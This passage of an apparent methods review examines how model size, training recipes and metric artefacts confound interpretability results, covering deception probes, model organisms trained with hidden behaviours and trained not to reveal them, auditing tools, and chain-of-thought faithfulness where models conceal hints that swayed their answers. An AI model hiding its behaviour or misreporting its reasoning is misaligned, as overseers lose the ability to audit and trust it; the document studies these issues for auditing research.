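
*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar claim without such a control. It examined a model with *latent attention*, which derives keys and values from one compressed vector, and found all five of the model's induction heads in a single layer. Earlier work had found induction heads in several layers of standard models. The paper hypothesizes that the compressed vector explains the difference. Comparing one model with earlier results can suggest this explanation but not confirm it, because the models again differ in much more than attention.

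### Deception probes and reasoning-tuned models

Fine-tuning creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested deception probes on ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters, and on 1.5B and 7B versions that DeepSeek had tuned for reasoning. Each model wrote persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and a probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of argument using the model's activations at the last token.

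The probes did little better than chance on the smallest models, reached about 80% on the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and exceeded 90% on the reasoning-tuned 7B model. Boxo and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with size and is higher still in reasoning models. The conclusion about reasoning models depends on one pair of 7B models, since both 1.5B models stayed below 70%. Their abstract mentions Llama models, but the methods section lists only the Qwen family.

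The models also wrote their own test material, so the probe's data changed along with the model. When told to argue for a wrong answer, the 14B model produced text that a judge classified as deceptive 79.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the 1.5B model. The researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but each model still had different texts. Reasoning tuning may also have changed the texts. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 points better than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at spotting deceptive arguments, but the gap narrowed when a reasoning model had written them. A probe might do better on a reasoning model because its deceptive and non-deceptive arguments differ more clearly, regardless of how the model represents deception internally. Running every model on one shared set of arguments would help separate these possibilities.

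The size trend did not appear in a later study of another family. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told four Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B to answer questions honestly or falsely. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, and 0.5 is chance. The two studies differ in family, questions and method of producing deception, so we can't tell which difference removed the trend. Kumar's task may be easier. The probes did just as well when a model was told to lie but answered correctly, which suggests that they partly detected the instruction.

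When the models answered in unusual styles, such as pirate speech or slang, the trend reversed. Probes did worse on larger models and fell to chance on the largest. Kumar then added four of the eight styles to the probes' training data for the 4B and 27B models. On the four styles left out, the average AUROC was 0.979 for 4B and 0.983 for 27B. He concludes that the probes' narrow training data caused the earlier decline with size. He also describes Gemma 3 as uniform enough to isolate the effect of size. This is nearly right, but the 1B model has one key-value head per layer and reads up to 32,000 tokens, while the larger three have four and read up to 128,000.

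### Sixty-one versions of three behaviours

Researchers who make their own model organisms can avoid much of this confounding by choosing which model gets which training. But their choices can also affect how easily an interpretability method succeeds. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms with 1B to 32B parameters from four families. They could reliably tell what the fine-tuning was about by subtracting the original model's activations from the organism's. They therefore warned that such organisms are unrealistically easy to interpret, and recommended mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

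Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used a different method to make model organisms harder to audit. The models often revealed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to reveal it. They also used two training methods, and the resulting models differed in how interpretable they were. However, the researchers did not make sure that all versions showed the behaviour equally often.

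Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did. They trained 61 organisms from two base models with about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, to show one of three harmless behaviours:

- giving false advice about baking cakes, such as using a 450°F oven (CakeBake);
- preferring Italian dishes when food comes up (ItalianFood);
- mentioning submarines in discussions of war (MilitarySubmarine).

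Three of their training methods start from a finished chat model. *Transcript distillation* fine-tunes it on conversations that show the behaviour. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses invented articles, advertisements and similar texts that incorporate the behaviour. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to favour, in each pair of answers, the one that shows the behaviour. Each method has one version that uses only this material and one that adds an equal amount of unrelated data, giving six versions in total.

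The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats the preference-training stage from OLMo's development, with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added to instil the behaviour. Combining the seven methods with three behaviours and two base models gives 42 organisms. The rest are 14 retrained CakeBake models and five MilitarySubmarine models with a different data source.

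A behaviour may be easier to detect simply because a model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the versions of each behaviour were about equally strong. Among the OLMo models, false cake advice appeared in 23% to 31% of relevant answers, Italian food in 9% to 15%, and submarines in 75% to 81%. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because an outside reader could often guess the behaviour from ordinary output.

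Because of the matching, the methods differ in amount of training. For CakeBake on OLMo, integrated DPO used 378,301 examples and unmixed document training used 960. The study can therefore show that a whole training recipe makes a difference, but not which part of it is responsible.

### Reading a behaviour with an activation oracle

One of the interpretability methods tested was the *activation oracle*, a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using it to look for an unknown behaviour takes several steps:

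1. Run 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour through the organism and through a reference model without the behaviour, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
2. Insert these differences into the oracle's own activations and ask it, in general terms, to describe what they contain.
3. Give 250 of the descriptions to a language model that does not know the behaviour, and ask it to guess what the fine-tuning changed.
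4. Have a judge compare the guess with the truth.

The researchers made 240 such guesses per organism, using two layers, and reported the accuracy for the better layer. These guesses reuse the same activations, and the published confidence intervals do not account for that reuse.

The other main methods were steering with the activation differences, the logit lens and the closely related Jacobian lens. The *logit lens* treats activations from an inner layer as if they came from the last one and shows which words they would make most likely. Its score is the total probability of the words among the top 100 that relate to the behaviour. Each OLMo organism's highest score across the three layers tested was as follows.

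| Training method | CakeBake | ItalianFood | MilitarySubmarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.687 |
| Documents, mixed data | 0.021 | 0.001 | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 0.024 | 0.000 | excluded |

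For submarines, the score is 20 times as high after unmixed transcript training as after integrated DPO. The highest-scoring method also differs by behaviour: documents for cakes, integrated DPO for Italian food and transcripts for submarines. Many of the small values are no higher than noise, seemingly including the 0.024 for Italian food, which comes from a middle layer where the researchers found a signal above noise only for submarines. Without that layer, DPO with mixed data leads for Italian food at 0.019, so the order still differs from that for the other two behaviours. If a benchmark used only one of these recipes, the choice of recipe would greatly change how well the logit lens appeared to work.

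Rankings of the training methods did not carry over reliably between base models either. The OLMo and Gemma rankings were similar on ItalianFood, quite different on CakeBake, and partly similar on submarines. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO came lowest or nearly lowest for activation oracles and steering, whatever the behaviour and base model. The logit lens on ItalianFood was an exception.

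### Unrelated data and distilled students

The advice to mix in unrelated data was not well supported. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo organisms, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable decrease with as little as one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour, while Szablewski and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

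Matching the models on behaviour strength may account for part of the disagreement. Mixed models often needed more training to show the behaviour as often as unmixed ones (13,504 examples instead of 2,688 for CakeBake with DPO), which could cancel the benefit of dilution. Duplicates may also have affected the result. They made up about 36% of the dataset that supplied most of the unrelated examples, so the mixed training was less varied than intended.

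Distillation had a much larger effect. The researchers used each organism as a teacher and trained a clean copy of the other base model on its answers. Teacher and student had different base models because related models can pass on traits through hidden signals in text. The researchers trained 96 students and reported results for 87 after exclusions. Some of the 96 had teachers that were ordinary models prompted with a description of the behaviour.

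Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. The average fell for every behaviour and both base models, by between 5.3 and 55 percentage points. The identification rate was lowest for students of DPO teachers, at 5.6%, compared with 21.7% for students of document-trained teachers and 28.9% for students of transcript-trained teachers.

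One explanation from Szablewski and colleagues is that ordinary organisms learn from stylistically unnatural text, which leaves a signature in their activations. On this account, a student does not inherit the signature because it learns from its teacher's normal way of answering. This fits the DPO results. However, students of prompted teachers also learned from a model's own answers, yet oracles identified their behaviour comparatively often. Some of those students revealed the behaviour in unrelated conversations, which may explain the exception. Either way, distillation alone does not seem to make a behaviour hard to find.

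### Ten seeds of one recipe or ten recipes?

To test whether such large differences were just noise from training, Szablewski and colleagues retrained all seven OLMo CakeBake models with two new data orders each. The scores barely changed for almost all of the models, and the few larger changes were still much smaller than the differences between training methods. They had the resources to run this test for only one behaviour, cake advice, which was hard to detect. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so the test may underestimate the noise for the other behaviours. All the reruns also started from the same pretrained checkpoints, so they don't measure noise from pretraining.

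Changing the data source had a clearer effect. For submarines, the researchers replaced examples adapted from existing datasets with fully synthetic ones while keeping the behaviour about as strong. The new model organisms were generally harder to interpret with the logit lens and steering, and the training methods ranked differently.

The usual advice is to train more seeds, but extra runs of one recipe cannot reduce the error that comes from differences between recipes, just as extra prompts for one model cannot reduce the error that comes from differences between models. Suppose that the standard deviation is 25 percentage points between recipes and 3 between runs of one recipe. Ten runs of one recipe then estimate the average across recipes with a standard error of 25 points, while one run of each of ten recipes gives 8. A researcher with only the ten runs of one recipe would see scores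 that agree closely and calculate a standard error of about 1 point, with no sign that another recipe gives a different answer.

### What the recipes change

Side effects of training may be part of the reason. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retested 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that recipes with similar behaviour rates differed in how much they damaged the model's chat quality and written reasoning. The logit lens worked better on less damaged organisms. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.61 with chat quality. But the 19 organisms cover three behaviours, which differ in both logit-lens scores and amount of training. If the correlations pool all three, they may partly come from differences between the behaviours rather than from damage.

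Their experiment with another suite, Pando, is better designed for this question. Its organisms follow a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO instead of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, keeping the base model and the rule the same. The original organisms had kept 85.7% of the base model's chat score and 46.7% of its natural reasoning score, and retraining recovered a significant part of both losses. The logit lens also tended to improve most at helping to find the rule where general knowledge and chat quality improved most. All 80 pairs use the same 2B base model, so the experiment provides good evidence about the effect of training method in that model but no evidence about the effect of size.

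The two studies differ somewhat on what makes an organism realistic. Integrated DPO imitates real development and usually made behaviours harder to find. Staying close to the base model is also a kind of realism, but it made behaviours easier to find with the logit lens. An organism can be realistic in one of these ways and not the other, so calling a recipe "realistic" does not show how well a method will work on a model that acquired its behaviour naturally.

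A study that compares model organisms of different sizes also has to decide what to keep constant. Szablewski and colleagues needed 2,688 examples for OLMo and 384 for Gemma to reach the same behaviour strength with unmixed DPO on CakeBake, although the two base models are about the same size. If researchers use one recipe at 1B, 7B and 70B, the strength of the behaviour will probably change with size. If they adjust the recipe to keep the strength equal, the training changes with size instead. Using several recipes at each size would at least show whether the size trend depends on this choice.

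## Can the measure itself produce a size trend?

A score can rise or fall with model size even when the property of interest stays the same. The score expected by chance may depend on the network's width or depth. The score may also partly reflect general ability, which usually grows with size, or it may reach a ceiling or depend on a cut-off. Testing more models or matching their training doesn't fix these problems and only gives a more precise estimate of a misleading trend.

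### Do networks become more alike as they grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which says that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. They reported this convergence even between image models and text models. If they are right, a finding about one large model's representations is more likely to carry over to another large model.

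The usual test uses about a thousand images with captions. A vision model processes the images and a language model processes the captions, so each item gets one vector of activations from each model. The two sets of vectors have different coordinates, so researchers compare how the items are arranged in each set.

Global measures use the similarities between all pairs of items. A common one is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

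CKA = Σ *aᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *aᵢⱼ*² × Σ *bᵢⱼ*²).

Here *aᵢⱼ* is the inner product of the vectors for items *i* and *j* in one model, after subtracting the average vector, and *bᵢⱼ* is the same quantity in the other model. The sums include each item paired with itself. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match perfectly.

Local measures depend only on which items are close together. To compute the *mutual nearest neighbours* score, researchers find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, then average the share that the two lists have in common.

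The chance level of CKA rises with width. In a very wide network, the vectors of unrelated items tend to be almost perpendicular, so every item resembles only itself. Two wide networks share this pattern even if they have nothing else in common, so their CKA is high. For *n* items and random vectors with *d* independent coordinates of equal variance, the chance level is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these figures. For the neighbour score, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

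Deeper models also have more chances to get a high score by luck. Nobody knows in advance which layers will match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Trott's search for the best previous-token head had the same weakness, because the larger models had more heads to choose from.

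### Shuffling the captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems by measuring the chance level separately for every pair of models:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
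3. Repeat the whole search over layers and record the highest score again. Any similarity now comes from chance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 500.
5. Sort the real score together with the 500 shuffled ones. The 476th of these 501 scores is the chance threshold *c*, so at most 5% of them lie above it.
6. Rescale the real score:

calibrated score = max(0, (observed − *c*) / (1 − *c*)).

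Calibration turns a score at or below the threshold into 0 and leaves a perfect match at 1. In an invented example, a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.35, and a large model has a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.61. The raw scores differ by 0.20, but both calibrated scores are 0.23.

Step 3 has to repeat the search because the search inflates the score. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper networks. They also tested real vision models from two families on the same 1,024 images, and the threshold rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88).

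They then reanalysed all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's rank in ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
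| Mutual nearest neighbours, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures mostly disappeared, but the trend in local neighbourhoods remained. The second row suggests that the search over layers contributed to the trend as well as width, because that version of CKA already corrects for width and still had a trend of 0.65.

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but the calibrated global scores no longer rose clearly with ability. A real global trend remains possible, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, from three families. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.45 among 12 independent models has a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.81. Gröger and colleagues claim only that there is little evidence for such a trend.

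The models' representations are similar in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours. A version of CKA that counts only very small distances gave raw scores near 1. After calibration, the scores fell to about zero, and for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance.

### Local or global, order or distance

You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that this comparison is also confounded. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only one trend survived.

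They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected the 1,024 items with a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of each tree's 1,023 links that the two models have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this score also generally rose with capability. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

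It is less clear how far this extends. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. This may be why the tree score and the neighbour score rank the 204 pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

Next, You and colleagues required the lengths of shared links to match too. They gave each shared link the weight

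exp(−|log(*D*₁/*D*₂)| / *s*),

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two models, after putting both on a common scale, and *s* is the tolerance. With *s* = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. Stricter settings must lower the scores, but they also flattened the trend with capability, for the neighbour and tree scores alike. At *s* = 0.01, less than 6% of the original scores remained, and trends are harder to detect in scores so close to zero.

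The follow-up mostly reuses the same models and images, so it is a better test of the choice of measure than of whether the trend would hold in other models. But it also finds a similar pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. Both papers support the narrower claim that relationships between items converge more than exact distances do.

### Is the larger model just better at the task?

Larger models are better at most things, so any score that relies on knowledge or good writing will tend to rise with size. Some faithfulness scores for written reasoning also track accuracy. A *capability control* measures the relevant ability separately, so researchers can see whether the interpretability score improves more than the ability does.

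In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) used such a control to study *self-interpretation*, in which researchers insert one of a model's activation vectors into a prompt in place of a word and ask the model what the word means. The answers are unreliable without further training, so Pepper and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a simple function that transforms the vector before insertion, and left the model unchanged.

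They compared Qwen-2.5 models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters. They took the vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about factorials", covering almost 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and subtracted the average over all topics from each vector. The adapter computes *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the vector, and the matrix *W* and the vector *b* are learned in training.

Each description was scored by using a text-search model to find the 100 topics closest to it and checking whether the right one was among them. Guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. Every model scored under 2% without an adapter, but scores rose steadily with model size when an adapter was used.

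For the control, Pepper and colleagues named a topic and asked the model to describe it without using the name, any part of it or an obvious synonym, as in the party game Taboo. They scored these descriptions with the same search. If a model knows nothing about a topic, or describes it badly, both scores are lower. The Taboo score was higher than the self-interpretation score at every size, but it levelled off at an intermediate size while self-interpretation kept improving. They conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than the models' general ability to describe the topics.

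They also compared the models on only the 1,559 topics that all four could describe well enough for the search to rank the right topic first. This control is stricter because it keeps larger models from gaining an advantage through topics that only they can describe that well.

Neither control removes the effect of the adapter's own size. The number of entries in the matrix *W* is the square of the model's width, so the adapter has about 13 million trainable parameters for the 7B model and 67 million for the 72B model. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, so their adapters are the same size. At each model's best layer, the search ranked the right topic first for 39.9% of topics with the 14B model and 32.3% with the 32B model, which broke the upward trend.

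Pepper and colleagues suggest that the equal adapters may partly explain the 32B model's result, along with the unusually early position of its best layer. Equal adapters could explain why the model gains nothing, but not why it does worse. If adapter size does matter, some of the 72B model's gain may also come from its larger adapter. The average over the middle half of the layers rises with each increase in model size, so the shape of the trend depends on whether researchers average those layers or pick the best one.

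The comparison also includes only four models, all from one family. Four unrelated scores would rise at every step by chance one time in 24. The published error bars don't show how much the scores would change with a retrained adapter or a second 32B model.

For two Llama models, the direction of the size trend depends on whether the untrained baseline is subtracted. The vectors were features from sparse autoencoders, and the model itself wrote short conversations to match each description. The score was the share of conversations that activated the feature, so a model that writes better might score higher with equally good descriptions. With a simple adapter, the 8B model scored 59.2% and the 70B model scored 66.8%. Without training, they scored 36.4% and 48.1%. The larger model scored higher in both cases, but the adapter improved its score by only 18.7 points, compared with 22.8 for the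 smaller model. The two models also had different autoencoders, so this pair is poor evidence about the effect of size in either direction.

### Ceilings

Comparing scores with a control can mislead when the control's scores are close to the maximum. Suppose scores follow an S-shaped curve, so that equal steps in ability raise them from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. If the control starts two steps ahead of self-interpretation, the scores are 88% and 50%, a gap of 38 points. After both abilities improve by two steps, the scores are 98% and 88%, so the gap is only 10 points even though the control is still two steps ahead.

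Self-interpretation appears to be catching up in this example, although both abilities improved equally. The same could have happened with the Qwen models if their Taboo scores levelled off because they were near the highest score the search allows. The result would then show that self-interpretation improves with size, but not that it improves faster than the ability to describe topics.

A measure can also hide differences between models when they all score near its maximum. Kumar's deception probes had near-perfect scores on clean data at all four sizes of Gemma 3, but they were less robust in the larger models, largely because of how he had trained the probes.

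### Cut-offs

Many scores count only the items above some cut-off, and changing the cut-off rule can reverse a trend. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives an example from models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Researchers often treat strong attention between two genes in such a model as a sign that one regulates the other, and compare the strongest links with a database of known regulatory pairs.

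Kendiukhov analysed runs of one such model, scGPT, at three sizes with three seeds each, using 200, 1,000 or 3,000 kidney cells. The comparison here is between numbers of cells analysed, not between sizes of the model or its training set. One score, *F1*, used only the top-ranked gene pairs, combining the share of those pairs that are in the database with the share of database pairs that were selected. F1 fell between 200 and 1,000 cells in all nine runs (p = 0.002) and again between 1,000 and 3,000 in seven of them. But AUROC, which uses the whole ranking, rose from 0.86 to 0.93 and did not fall in any run.

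Both results can be correct. Imagine 10,000 gene pairs, of which 100 are real regulatory pairs. At first, 30 of the real pairs are in the top 100 and the other 70 are scattered at random. F1 for the top 100 is 0.30 and AUROC is about 0.65. Later, only 10 real pairs are in the top 100, but the other 90 are all in the top 1,000. F1 falls to 0.10 and AUROC rises to about 0.95. A biologist who can test only 100 pairs in the laboratory would prefer the first ranking. AUROC is more useful for finding out whether attention contains any information about regulation.

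Kendiukhov recommends reporting both kinds of score, but one argument in the paper mixes them. The paper argues that the decline is specific to attention because links based on simple correlations between genes kept a stable AUROC as the number of cells grew. But the attention links declined only on F1, and their AUROC improved. The comparison changes both the measure and the type of link, so it cannot show which one explains the difference.

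A high AUROC doesn't prove that attention reveals regulation, either. In a separate test, researchers used attention in a second model, Geneformer, to predict which genes would change after another gene was suppressed. Attention had an AUROC of 0.70, but ranking genes by how much their activity varied gave 0.88. Predictions based on a few such basic facts about each gene did not improve when attention was added.

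Cut-offs may affect size trends in circuits too. In the Pythia study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the copying circuit took up a much smaller share of the edges in the largest model than in the smallest. But the extraction method kept only edges with a large enough effect. If a larger network spreads the same behaviour over more edges, each edge has a smaller effect, and fewer will pass a fixed cut-off. The circuit would then take up a smaller share of the larger network even if the behaviour were no more concentrated there than in the smaller one.

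## Have size trends held up when more models were tested?

One widely repeated claim is that larger models write less faithful chains of thought. It comes from a 2023 study of one family of models, and several researchers have since tested it, or a similar claim, on other models.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a series of unreleased models from the AI company Anthropic, with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. They expected a large model to often reach its answer before writing anything. Any reasoning it then wrote would be *post hoc*, and there would be no strong reason to believe it.

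To measure this, they had each model answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, and counted how often the two answers matched. A high match rate means that the model relies little on its written reasoning. They used eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school science to algebra. They had also run more detailed tests on a 175B model, such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, and ranking the tasks by match rate gave much the same order as those tests.

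The 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other model on six. On most tasks, reliance on reasoning fell steadily from 13B upwards. Lanham and colleagues suggested that models below 13B could not use reasoning well, since it hardly improved their accuracy, and that models above 13B did not need it.

They checked this with addition problems, varying the difficulty by using 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models relied less on their reasoning at each difficulty, and models of a given size relied on it less when the sums were easier. This supports the explanation better than the eight tasks alone, because the difficulty changed while the models stayed the same.

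The exact size at which the trend turns is less certain, because it depends on a single 13B model, which has the peak value on all six tasks. Lanham and colleagues also say that they had no separate way to find out how the models actually reached their answers.

### The same test on other families

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on models that anyone can download. They tested three Llama 2 chat models, six Pythia models fine-tuned with DPO (70M to 2.8B), and six FLAN models from Google (77M to 20B). They call the rate of matching answers "unfaithfulness".

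In Llama 2, unfaithfulness increased with size, so any reversal of the trend would have to be below 7B. With the answer options shuffled, unfaithfulness averaged 57.8% for 7B, 60.3% for 13B and 65.0% for 70B across the eight benchmarks. It rose at both steps on only three benchmarks, and on two it was lower for the 70B model than for the 7B model. The 70B model also ran with 4 bits per parameter, as in the study by Yeo and colleagues. On addition problems, the 13B model had the lowest unfaithfulness. This appears to match the 2023 result, but the middle of three models would be lowest a third of the time by chance.

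The FLAN models up to 11B showed no particular trend. The Pythia models showed a V-shape similar to Anthropic's, but with the turn at 1B.

Lanham and colleagues' explanation can't account for the reversal in the Pythia trend, because none of these six models did reliably better than guessing. The smallest one scored 100% on TruthfulQA without reasoning, but only because the right answer is always A in the benchmark's original order and the model always picked A. Once the options were shuffled, its accuracy was 26%. A model that always picks the same letter also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so the measure makes it look extremely unfaithful.

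The published scores for each benchmark show how much depends on the order of the options. These are the averages over all eight:

| Pythia DPO model | Unfaithfulness, original order | Unfaithfulness, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| 160M | 81.7% | 99.4% |
| 410M | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| 1B | 23.7% | 35.6% |
| 1.4B | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| 2.8B | 30.0% | 29.3% |

In the original order, the average is lowest at 1B and then rises, but in the shuffled order it keeps falling through 2.8B. The large drop between 410M and 1B appears in both orders, but it mostly reflects that the larger models were no longer stuck on one letter.

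### Correcting for a favourite letter

Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by a measure of how attached the model is to particular letters:

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers that stay the same with reasoning / share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled.

They measured the denominator without reasoning. A model that always answers A keeps its letter every time in both tests, so its score is 1/1 = 1. A model that picks at random among four options keeps its letter a quarter of the time in both, which also gives 1. But a model that always answers correctly scores about 4, because it keeps its letter every time with reasoning but only about a quarter of the time after shuffling, which usually moves the right answer to a different letter.

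The correction flattened the Pythia curve because models that can't do the task should all score about 1 under it, whether they always pick the same letter or guess. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness still rose with size after the correction.

The examples also show a problem with the corrected score, which mostly depends on whether the model knows the answers. Bentham and colleagues found that the corrected score had an R² of 0.740 with accuracy, compared with 0.025 before the correction. (*R²* is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.) Each point is one model on one benchmark, so the comparison includes at most 15 models, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect a strong link.

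Some of the link exists even without the correction, because a model that is right 90% of the time both with and without reasoning must give matching answers on at least 80% of questions. It will look unfaithful however accurately it describes its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues advise against using this rate as a measure of faithfulness. The original finding that capable models often don't need to write out their reasoning on easy questions may well be right, but it is little evidence of whether the reasoning is accurate when they do.

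### Twelve reasoning models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer models trained to reason at length. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A model's faithfulness score is the percentage of these switches in which it did. Scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

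This study measures whether the reasoning mentions a known influence on the answer, while Lanham and colleagues (2023) measured whether the answer depends on the reasoning. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so this isn't a strict replication of the 2023 study.

Young found no strong relationship between faithfulness and size (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0% for faithfulness. He concludes that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than size does.

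An R² of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. The fit can include only 11 of the 12 models because one developer has not disclosed its model's size. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.39 to 0.75, so the study doesn't show a strong trend, but it can't rule out a moderate or even fairly strong one.

The result also depends on what counts as size. Six of the 12 models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. Young measured size by active parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for example, has 685 billion parameters but only 37 billion active ones. Refitting his published scores against total parameters raises R² from 0.07 to 0.55, with a correlation of 0.74 and a p-value of about 0.01.

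That makes the study poor evidence that size is unimportant, but it doesn't establish a size trend either. Choosing a definition of size after seeing the scores makes it more likely that a trend will appear by chance. The models with the most parameters also tend to be the most capable, and across all 12 models, faithfulness has a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on the questions without hints.

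The comparison between the two 32B models is fragile too. Young also scored the reasoning by a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. By that method the gap is only 5.4 points (66.5% against 71.9%). The closest the sample comes to comparing sizes within one family is the 7B and 32B OLMo models, and their ranking depends on the scoring method. The judge scored the 7B model lower than the 32B model (56.9% against 81.0%), but the second method scored it higher (80.2% against 71.9%).

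The 12 models come from nine families, six of which have only one model each. Family labels nearly identify the individual models, so they would account for much of the variation in almost any score.

Results from different studies of hints are also hard to combine. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while an earlier study reported 39% for the same model. This difference is larger than the gap between the two 32B models. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and looser criteria for acknowledgement may explain it.

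### When larger models look more faithful

Some of the largest recent studies have found the opposite of the 2023 trend, using other measures. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written reasoning) from explanatory faithfulness (whether the explanation describes what influenced the answer). Inserting mistakes tests causal faithfulness and editing the question tests explanatory faithfulness, which may help explain why two of the scores Yeo and colleagues reported for Llama-2 moved in opposite directions.

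Siegel and colleagues studied the second kind. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one case, changing "building" to "greyish building" reversed the answer of a 72B Qwen model, but its explanation didn't mention the colour.

A score that counted only these unmentioned words would be easy to game, because a model could avoid these failures by repeating the whole question in its explanation. One of their scores is therefore the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating the whole question doesn't raise this score, because the explanation then mentions unimportant words as often as important ones.

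One study tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and reports that faithfulness improved with size within each family. This is much better evidence for a size trend than any comparison of three models. The sample is effectively smaller than 75, though, because 41 of the models are instruction-tuned and 34 are pretrained, and an instruction-tuned model is usually a further-trained copy of a pretrained one. Faithfulness scores also rose with task accuracy, so the trend may partly reflect general ability, as with other measures that change with size.

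Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts its answer to a similar question, for example about a patient who differs in one or two details. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without. The score is

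(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the share of the predictor's errors that explanations fix. If explanations raise its accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

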